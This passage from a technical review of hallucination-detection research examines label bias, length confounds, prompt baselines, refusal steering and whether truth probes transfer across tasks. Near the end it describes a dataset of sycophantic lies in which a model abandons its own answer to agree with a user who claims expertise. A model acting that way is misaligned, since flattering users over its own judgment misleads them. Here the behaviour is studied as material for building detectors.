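| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

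All six detectors did worse on Mistral with the judge's labels, but three did better on Llama, some only slightly. The largest drop that Janiak and colleagues emphasise, 45.9%, is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives a drop of 31.5%, which is still large.

Answer length, in the last row, explains much of the pattern. It beat every detector on both models under ROUGE-L labels because those labels largely reflect length. On NQ-Open, length alone predicted the ROUGE-L labels for Mistral with an AUROC of 0.934, but the judge's labels with only 0.634. EigenScore and eRank, which lost the most on Llama, also correlated strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89). For eRank, this is partly because it estimates how many directions the hidden states effectively use. Since *n* hidden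 states cannot span more than *n* directions, a very short answer must score low.

Janiak and colleagues confirmed that length distorts the results by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which makes them longer without adding any claim. Four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

The choice of labels also changes the comparison between models. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 24.2% of Llama's answers and 7.8% of Mistral's as correct, which makes Llama look three times as accurate. The judge labelled 43.2% and 39.0% as correct. Mistral was apparently not much worse at answering, but it used more words. Putting five short worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Each detector's average AUROC on Llama then differed by no more than about 0.03 between the two sets of labels, though the AUROC for perplexity on Mistral still fell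 from 0.777 to 0.635.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, which the researchers had chosen to highlight conflicts between the judge and ROUGE-L. When the judge labelled an answer hallucinated, people agreed 73.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for ROUGE-L. Given this selection, the figures indicate which label source is better, but not how often either is wrong on ordinary answers. The judge is instructed to check whether the answer matches the reference, so a correct name followed by a false date may still pass. The comparison does not address this weakness.

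A trained probe is more at risk of benefiting from the bias in the ROUGE-L labels than these six detectors, which never saw the labels and so could benefit only by accident. Training adjusts a probe to predict the labels, including their bias, and a hidden state at the end of an answer probably contains information about the answer's length.

### Random and systematic label errors

Label errors can make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the errors are random. Suppose that half of the answers are really hallucinated, that a detector's true AUROC is *A*, and that each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the answer. The measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled hallucinated with a random one labelled correct. Both labels may be right, both may be wrong, or only one may be wrong.

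| What the two answers really are | Share of pairs | Chance that the one labelled hallucinated scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − e)² | A |
| Both labels are wrong | e² | 1 − A |
| One label is wrong, so both belong to the same class | 2e(1 − e) | ½ |

Adding up the three products gives

measured AUROC = (1 − e)²A + e²(1 − A) + e(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)A

If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.815. A perfect detector scores 0.85, and guessing still scores 0.5. Random errors shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which of two detectors scores higher, apart from chance variation. A researcher who knows the error rate *e* can calculate the true AUROC.

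Even careful human labels impose such a limit. If the two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study made random errors independently and equally often, their 9.7% disagreement rate implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect detector would then score about 0.95, and differences between detectors above that level would mean little.

Labelling errors that depend on answer length have a different effect. Suppose there are 400 answers, 100 in each of four groups: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong. A labeller labels every short answer correctly but calls every long one hallucinated, so it mislabels the 100 long, correct answers. The table shows how three detectors would perform.

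| What the detector flags | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Answers that are long, wrong or both | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The 300 answers labelled hallucinated include 200 long ones, while the 100 labelled correct are all short. A detector that uses only length therefore orders two thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, which gives a score of 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector of errors gets the same score. A detector that reproduces the labeller's mistakes would score highest, and training a probe on these labels would push it towards reproducing them. More data would not help, because the mistakes in the new labels would follow the same rule.

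A judge's errors can have the same effect when they depend on style. If a judge tends to mark confidently worded answers as correct, a probe can raise its score by detecting confidence.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on real data, but they did not use hidden-state probes or isolate the effect of length. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts, some of them very long. Each sentence received up to six votes from human annotators. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time during training, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers combined several votes.

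They then tested detectors against the human labels and four flawed sets. A judge model produced one set, which agreed with the human labels in 74.9% of cases. Another came from flipping 15% of the human labels at random. The other two, which the table leaves out, came from the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. Two of the detectors used the judge model's prompt, one with three worked examples added and the other with further automatic optimisation. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other sampled answers. The last detector is a version of Mistral 7B that the researchers finetuned on human labels. The table shows each detector's accuracy.

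| Detector | Human labels | Judge's labels | Human labels with 15% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with worked examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.578 |
| Finetuned Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.605 |

The judge's labels contain more errors than the randomly flipped ones, yet they make the two judge-based detectors look almost 20 points better than they are, because these detectors make many of the same mistakes as the labels. SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate of the four detectors with human labels but is far behind with the judge's labels. Chen and colleagues mainly report F1, which seems to be higher for all four detectors with the judge's labels. For SelfCheckGPT and the finetuned model, that gain is probably an artefact, since their accuracy fell and F1 tends to rise when the labels contain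 more positives.

The random flips lowered every score. The two judge-based detectors lost about as much as theory predicts. Measured accuracy follows the same formula as AUROC, even when the classes are unbalanced, so an accuracy of 0.738 should fall to 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.738, or 0.667, and the actual figure was 0.656. The other two detectors lost more, perhaps because the researchers chose their cut-offs to maximise F1 rather than accuracy.

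Errors in the training labels had a smaller measured effect. The finetuned model's F1 on clean test labels was 0.663 after training on clean labels, and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on four kinds of flawed labels. Chen and colleagues' introduction singles out systematic errors as harmful, but this experiment found no significant difference between systematic and random ones. Testing the probe on labels from a different and better source may matter more. In the example with 400 answers, a human check of the long ones would expose a probe that had learned to detect length.

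### Refusals, partly correct answers and outdated references

Even if every label source applied its criterion perfectly, researchers would still have to make some labelling decisions, such as how to treat refusals. A model that answers "I am not sure" has made no false claim, but it hasn't answered the question either. Janiak and colleagues count such refusals as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for several models, counts them as truthful. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second. Valjakka and colleagues don't count refusals or vague answers as hallucinations unless they contradict the reference or contain a specific false detail. Orgad and colleagues left refusals out.

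Refusals can make up a large part of the data. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open and 924 of the 4,150 in SQuAD. In each dataset, these refusals were about 27% of the answers that Janiak and colleagues labelled hallucinated. Refusals usually have recognisable wording, so a probe could catch more than a quarter of these "hallucinations" by detecting a phrase. On data that counts refusals as truthful, the same probe would wrongly score them as hallucinations. Leaving refusals out avoids both problems, but the results then cover only questions that the model tried to answer.

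In the opposite case, the reference itself is a refusal, such as "I have no comment", so a literal comparison leaves nothing for the answer to contradict. Valjakka and colleagues tried a longer instruction with a rule that any confident, specific answer to such a question counts as a hallucination. Overall, the labels from this instruction agreed with the human labels no better than those from the shorter correctness instruction.

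Partly correct answers also need a rule. Under both formal criteria, a single bad claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. Chen and colleagues use a similar rule to combine their sentence labels. They give each answer the strictest label of any of its sentences, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

This rule links the labels to length even when every label is right. Suppose that each claim a model makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims then contains at least one false claim with probability

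1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 5% for an answer with one claim and 40% for an answer with ten. Length would therefore predict the labels even though the model is equally reliable on each claim. Length predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of about 0.64, which may partly reflect longer answers being more likely to contain an error, so not every correlation with length is a labelling error. Labelling each entity separately, as Obeso and colleagues did, removes this effect.

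Reference answers also go out of date. NATO had 29 members in 2018 and 32 after Sweden joined in 2024. If a dataset from 2018 gives the answer as 29, a model with newer training data that answers "32" is labeled as hallucinating under both formal criteria, because y_fact is 1 for any claim that contradicts the reference, even a true one. An older model that answers "29" is labeled correct. A probe trained on many such questions would learn to treat current information as an error, and newer models would have more of their correct answers mislabeled. To avoid this, a researcher can restrict the dataset to facts that don't change, or have someone look up the answer whenever a model contradicts the reference.

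### Labels for another model's answers

Hallucination labels made for one model's answers do not fit another model's. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, human labellers marked 134 of Llama's 300 answers as hallucinated, 114 of Gemma's and 153 of Mistral's. The labels for Gemma and Mistral must therefore differ on at least 39 questions, and probably on more, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Reusing Gemma's labels for Mistral would mislabel at least 13% of the answers, even if the human labellers made no mistakes.

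The quality of a label source also varies with the model whose answers it labels. GPT-5.4 with the correctness instruction reached a κ of 0.779 on Llama's answers and 0.766 on Gemma's, but only 0.619 on Mistral's. A judge validated on one model's short answers may do considerably worse on a model that writes longer ones.

A probe trained on one model does not work on another, even when the labels for both are correct. Deng and colleagues labelled each model's answers separately, trained an MLP on the hidden states of one model, and applied it to those of another. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The probe fails because each model learns its own arrangement of hidden states, so a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in one model has no particular meaning in another.

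When they instead used features based on the distances between different tokens' hidden states, AUROC rose to between 0.62 and 0.67, about the same as perplexity, which needs no training. Rathmayr and colleagues used a probe on a fixed observer, which avoids the problem, but testing such a probe on a new model's answers still requires labeling them.

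## Whether the probe reads the model or the question

Even with accurate labels, a probe may detect nothing about how a model produces its answers. Models get some kinds of question wrong more often than others, and their hidden states encode what a question is about. A probe can therefore predict many errors just by recognising the kind of question. Someone who knew the model's past results could predict them too by reading the question, without the hidden states.

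### Topic, date and difficulty

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions about films, half of them about films released after its training data ended. It answers 80 of the 100 questions about older films correctly and 10 of the 100 about newer ones, and every label is right. A probe that detects only the film's age gives all the older films the same high score and all the newer ones the same low score. The 90 correct and 110 wrong answers form 9,900 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 80 × 90 = 7,200 of them and ties in another 80 × 20 + 10 × 90 = 2,500, so

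AUROC = (7,200 + ½ × 2,500) / 9,900 = 0.85

Tested on the older films alone, the same probe would score 0.5. Topic and difficulty can have the same effect as dates, for example if a model answers history questions better than cinema questions.

A control task with random labels would not reveal the problem. If the researcher gives each question a random label, the film's age no longer predicts the label, and the probe's score falls to about 0.5 on new questions, so its selectivity is high. The control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorisation, but this probe has learned a real pattern in the questions.

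A prompt baseline does reveal when a probe's score could come from the question alone. The baseline is a classifier trained on the text of the questions, with the same labels and the same training and test sets. If the questions mention release years, this classifier can also reach 0.85, which shows that the hidden states were not needed for that score.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, checked these two things separately. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a problem about kinetic energy. They labelled a set as sensitive if changing the detail lowered Qwen2.5 7B's log-probability for the right answer by at least 0.5. A probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.760.

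Besides testing the probe against shuffled labels, the study compared it with predictors that use no hidden states. A classifier on the words of the problem reached 0.651, so the probe had learned more than the wording. But a classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. A paired test found this on a par with the probe, a result that shuffled labels could not have revealed.

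### A rule that knows only the task

A detector that uses only a single fact about the prompt can match some published detectors on RAGTruth, the collection of responses that Rathmayr and colleagues used. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data in JSON format. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often each task leads to hallucinations.

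| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 86% | 95% | 28% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 40% | 4% |
| Summarising news | 46% | 31% | 8% |

They then tested a rule that flags every description of a business and nothing else. Their figures for LLaMA-2 7B fit a test set of 150 responses per task, with 123 hallucinated descriptions, 52 hallucinated answers and 51 hallucinated summaries. On such a set, the rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 others (87.9%). The AUROC of a rule with only two possible scores is the average of these two rates, here 0.712.

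The table compares the rule with detectors that use the model's internal states. ReDeEP combines the model's attention to the supplied text with a measure of how much its learned knowledge changes the next-token prediction.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.704 |
| Task only | 0.712 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, scoring single tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, scoring longer pieces of text | 0.746 |

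The token version of ReDeEP scored much lower within each task than it did overall. Its AUROC was 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions, the last of which is worse than chance. A probe could also detect the task very easily. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise the JSON task from LLaMA-2 7B's last hidden state, and it made no ranking errors on the test set.

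Hidden states may also contain other information. The same researchers trained linear probes for hallucination and reported an AUROC of 0.690 on questions, 0.656 on descriptions and 0.638 on summaries, compared with 0.795 overall. The within-task figures may be too low. For questions and summaries, the reported AUROC equals the reported recall to four decimal places, which can result from calculating AUROC from yes/no predictions instead of the probe's scores. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe, which read the responses with a separate observer model, still averaged 0.859 within tasks. The confound inflates pooled results on RAGTruth by an amount that depends on the detector.

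### Obscure facts and four prompt baselines

RAGTruth's tasks are easy to separate once a researcher thinks to do it. The date of a fact is harder to deal with, because the obvious way to collect questions a model can't answer is to ask about events after its cutoff, when its training data ends. If the other questions are easy, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions designed to distinguish a probe that reads the model from one that reads the question. The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and each domain includes well-known facts, obscure facts from before the training cutoff, and facts from after it. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably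 in the training data, but a small model is likely to get it wrong.

Kazei mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, using greedy decoding. The model also labelled each of its own answers as correct, wrong or a refusal by comparing it with the reference answer.

| Category | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
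| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| Total | 784 | 235 | 147 | 402 |

A question's category partly predicts whether the model will answer correctly, without any other information about the question or the model's hidden states. Always guessing "not correct", which includes refusals, is right for 549 of the 784 questions, or 70.0%. Guessing "correct" for well-known facts and "not correct" for everything else is right 89 + 102 + 393 = 584 times, or 74.5%. Ranking the questions by category, with well-known facts first and later facts last, gives an AUROC of 0.68.

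Within a category, the domain also matters. Of the questions from before the cutoff, Qwen answered 77% correctly in history but only 27% in cinema. To measure what a classifier could learn from such patterns, Kazei trained four prompt baselines, each a logistic regression with different inputs:

1. The words and two-word phrases in the question, weighted by how distinctive they are.
2. Features of the text, including its length, the number of capitalised words and any year it mentions.
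3. The text features and the domain.
4. The text features, the domain and the category.

The probe was a logistic regression on the 16 main components of the hidden state at the last prompt token. Kazei compared the probe's accuracy at the best layer with that of the strongest baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the probe's gain in percentage points.

| What the classifier predicts | Most common label | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Gain |
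|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all such questions | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

The correctness probe scores 12.4 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but the best prompt baseline gains 10 of those points without using any hidden states. The remaining 2.4 points are within the variation between test folds. Some advantage would also be expected by chance, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four.

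The baseline with the category is demanding because it uses an annotator's judgement of whether the fact is obscure, which the question does not state. Without the category, the best baseline reaches 77.9%, 4.5 points below the probe. Even so, most of what the probe can predict about Qwen's correctness is predictable from the question.

The results differed for the other models. Kazei ran Llama 3.2 3B on samples of TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, and balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The probe beat the strongest prompt baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, because the probe's lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model.

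Llama also refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%, so the probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals. But when Kazei dropped all the refusals, gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained. Kazei suggests the explanation is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis.

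A prompt baseline can also be too weak. A classifier trained on word counts cannot learn that one singer is far more famous than another unless their names recur in the training questions, and Kazei acknowledges that a better text classifier could probably extract more. Cheang and colleagues found that fame, measured by page views, was enough to separate correct answers from errors about unfamiliar people with an AUROC of 0.87. Part of Llama's large gain may therefore reflect how famous the people and works in the questions are. Fame is unlikely to explain all of it, because Qwen's hidden states presumably encode fame too and gave a much smaller gain.

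There are other reasons for caution. Kazei is the study's only author and tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No one systematically checked ConfabQA's reference answers before the experiments. An automated audit of the 400 unverified questions about later events flagged 22 for wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous.

The finding that hidden states help more with refusals than with correctness depends partly on the labels and the choice of baseline. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled all of Qwen's answers using web search, its labels matched the original judge's for 87% of them. With the new labels, the probe's lead over the word-count baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness.

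### Pushing the model towards a refusal

Refusal is model behavior, so it must depend on the model's hidden states in a way that correctness need not. Qwen's refusals almost always begin with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei multiplied the refusal probe's direction by the matrix that turns the last hidden state into next-token scores, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe therefore largely detects whether the model is about to begin its answer with "as".

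In that case, one could wait for the word instead of using the probe. In a sample of 60 questions about later events, half of which the model refused and half of which it answered wrongly, all the refusals and 10% of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal word. A rule based on that word would be right for 57 of the 60 (95%), while the probe was right for 87.0% of the full set of such questions. The rule would not work as well for every model, because only 53% of the refusals in a similar sample from Gemma 2 2B began with one of the listed words.

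Kazei also tested whether the direction affects what Qwen does. Kazei added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at the last prompt token, near the end of the network, and left the rest of the generation alone. The table shows the outcomes for 30 questions of each kind. The size of the added vector is relative to the average length of the hidden state, and positive numbers point towards refusal.

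| Original answer and outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: begins like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong: becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal: remains a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal: becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct: remains correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

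Pushing the hidden states strongly along the direction made nearly every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. The others went on to make a false claim. One began "As of 2024, the Spanish-language musical crime film" and then named the wrong director. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing any hidden state, produced refusals in 37% of cases. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, after which the model generates text as usual.

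Random directions of the same length had little effect at moderate strength. At a push of −0.3, they left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place, whereas the refusal direction left 12. In Gemma, moderate pushes along the refusal direction turned 30–40% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. Llama gave too few wrong answers to later questions for a clear test.

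When the push stopped Qwen from refusing, its answers were mostly wrong, so it had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. Pushing along the correctness probe's direction did not help either, since at the largest strength 17% of the wrong answers became correct whether the push was towards "correct" or away from it. The interventions confirm that Qwen uses a signal for refusing, but they provide no evidence that it uses one for correctness.

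### Two answers to the same question

A prompt baseline only rules out the features that its designer thought to include. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question rules out every feature of the question, including its topic, date and difficulty, because a detector that reads only the question must give both answers the same score. The comparison requires random sampling, since greedy decoding produces only one answer per question. The probe also has to read at least part of the answer.

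Some experiments described earlier have this form. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to rank candidate answers to the same question, and Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among 30 candidate answers. Both probes read finished answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) asked whether a probe could make such comparisons while the model was still reasoning.

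The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin generated logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, then sampled four answers to each. A linear probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin filtered out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Kirin added this filter after finding a problem in an earlier test, where the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. In 56% of the answers in that test, this text already stated the correct conclusion.

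On the first set of questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while a baseline using the probabilities of the 48 tokens reached 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required.

| Predictor, harder questions | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
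| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

With the better baseline, the gain from the hidden states shrank from 0.153 to 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109), so question difficulty could account for much of the probe's success across questions. But difficulty could not explain why, in 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

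A simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, so the probe was still not detecting anything hidden from an outside reader. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the classifier was right 76% of the time and the probe 71%. Both may mainly have recognised reasoning that was heading for a hasty conclusion. The incorrect answer reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of these pairs, and the probe was right in 76% of those cases but in only 52% of the rest.

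The result is also narrow. Kirin found no clear effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs, and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the model. Both confidence intervals included 50%.

### What hidden states add to the output

If the text of an answer already reveals whether it is likely to be wrong, a detector may not need the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add to everything else available when the model answers. Their baseline *S* combines five sources: the answer chosen, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They define the gain from the hidden states *H* as

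gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

They trained a logistic regression on each source and another to combine the scores. The version with hidden states differs only in combining one more score, so the comparison is fair.

Both tasks concern computer security. In the open-ended task, a model reads a description of a weakness or attack method and gives its official code. An answer counts as an error if it contains any code that does not exist. The other task is multiple choice. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the model's full response included in the baseline. The last column, calculated from the same figures, reverses the comparison and shows what the baseline adds to the hidden states.

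| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain from hidden states | Gain from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 0.016 |

Extracting Qwen's hidden states differently raised the combined detector's open-ended gain on Qwen to 0.004, the same as on Llama. The probe's own AUROC rose much more, from 0.944 to 0.978.

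The high scores on the open-ended task are less informative than they appear. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the codes reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same invented codes appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier can memorise which ones are false. Li and colleagues wanted to keep each code in either the training or the test data but couldn't, because shared prompts and codes linked 99% of the answers into a single group.

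They divided the codes into five blocks and tested on blocks whose codes had played no part in the training labels. This changes the task somewhat, because an answer's label then depends only on the codes in its block. The baseline fell to 0.809, and the hidden states added 0.029. The baseline narrowly failed a check that it performed about as well as its best single source, so 0.029 may slightly overstate the gain. Still, the result suggests that the gain in the main experiment was tiny partly because the codes were easy to memorise.

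### What a small gain means

A small gain over a strong baseline does not show that hidden states lack information about correctness. In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen's open-ended baseline was already at 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011.

The gain also shrinks when two predictors contain much the same information, because whichever one the researcher adds second seems to contribute little. On the multiple-choice questions, the baseline adds less to the hidden states than the hidden states add to the baseline, but this doesn't mean that token probabilities contain no information about errors. Some overlap is inevitable, because the model computes those probabilities from its last hidden state.

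Li and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice test without the signals from generation, using only the text of the chosen option. Qwen's baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, though they consider the larger gain too imprecise to rely on. The detector that combined the baseline with hidden states still fell from 0.849 to 0.825, so the hidden states looked more valuable only because they were replacing the signals that had been removed.

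Pimentel and colleagues argue that hidden states cannot contain information that the text lacks, and their argument also applies to prompt baselines. With greedy decoding, an ideal classifier with unlimited training data could learn from the prompt alone which answers will be correct, and no probe could beat it. A prompt baseline therefore measures how much a simple classifier can learn from the question, and a probe's gain over this baseline means that the hidden states make correctness easier to predict.

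The reply does not support the stronger claim that an accurate probe shows the model knows when it is wrong. That claim needs positive evidence, and a probe that barely beats the best prompt baseline provides very little. Kazei's correctness probe on Qwen reaches 82.4% accuracy, while the best prompt baseline reaches 80.0%. The probe may be detecting something that the question does not reveal, but a gap of 2.4 points is weak evidence of that.

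Llama's gains of 21 to 25 points are much better evidence that the probe reads the model, although they could shrink if the baseline included the fame of the people and works in each question. A within-question test would be stricter still, but Kazei's probe read only the prompt, so it could not be tested this way. Kirin's probe passed that test on the logic questions, but so did a reader of the visible text.

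## Whether one truth signal holds across subjects and settings

A probe may detect information that the question alone does not reveal and still work only on material like its training data. Researchers hold three views on how widely a truth signal applies. The first is that models have a general truth direction, and probes fail to transfer because their training data are too narrow. Bürger and colleagues' results on unseen topics and German translations support this view. The second is that models encode correctness separately for each kind of task. The third is that the same hidden states contain some directions that work everywhere, some that work for a few domains and some that work for only one.

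### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the fullest case for separate directions. They had Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, used a judge model to label the answers, and trained a logistic regression probe for each dataset on the hidden state at the end of each answer. The datasets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and school mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs. Results were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

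The researchers then compared the probes' directions. The cosine between the TriviaQA and NQ directions was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That description is loose, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden states, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found directions closer to orthogonal when it compared school science, biology and TruthfulQA in five models. Most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value, and none was above 0.31.

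Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of their non-zero weights, while most pairs of probes shared less than 15%. The low overlap may exaggerate the difference between tasks, because the penalty tends to keep only one of several dimensions that carry the same information.

The study's best evidence comes from how probes perform across datasets, rather than from their angles or weights. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The researchers also used the seventh dataset's labels to find the best weighted sum of the directions from six separate probes, one for each of the other datasets. This combination still did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. A larger classifier, which routes each hidden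 state to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

Such failures matter when choosing a cut-off. Azizian and colleagues wanted a detector that would accept at most 30% of the incorrect answers on an unseen task. They tried conformal prediction, which uses extra labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate, provided new examples resemble the old ones. They also tried a version designed for new tasks. The table shows averages over the held-out tasks, and the middle column gives the error rate that a fifth of the cases exceeded.

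| Cut-off | Incorrect answers accepted | Exceeded in a fifth of cases | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last method kept errors reliably below the limit, and it rejected three quarters of the correct answers.

### A spectrum of directions

Poor transfer from one dataset to another is weak evidence against a general truth direction, because training on one dataset may fail to find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) base their argument on this point in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote or adapted five kinds of statements and presented most of them as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact". For ethics, the user described an action and the model's reply judged it.

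| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong action | "This is not wrong", about the same action |

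They added two datasets of lies, one of them sycophantic. To collect the sycophantic lies, they asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and proposed an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest examples, the user proposed the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not separate lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

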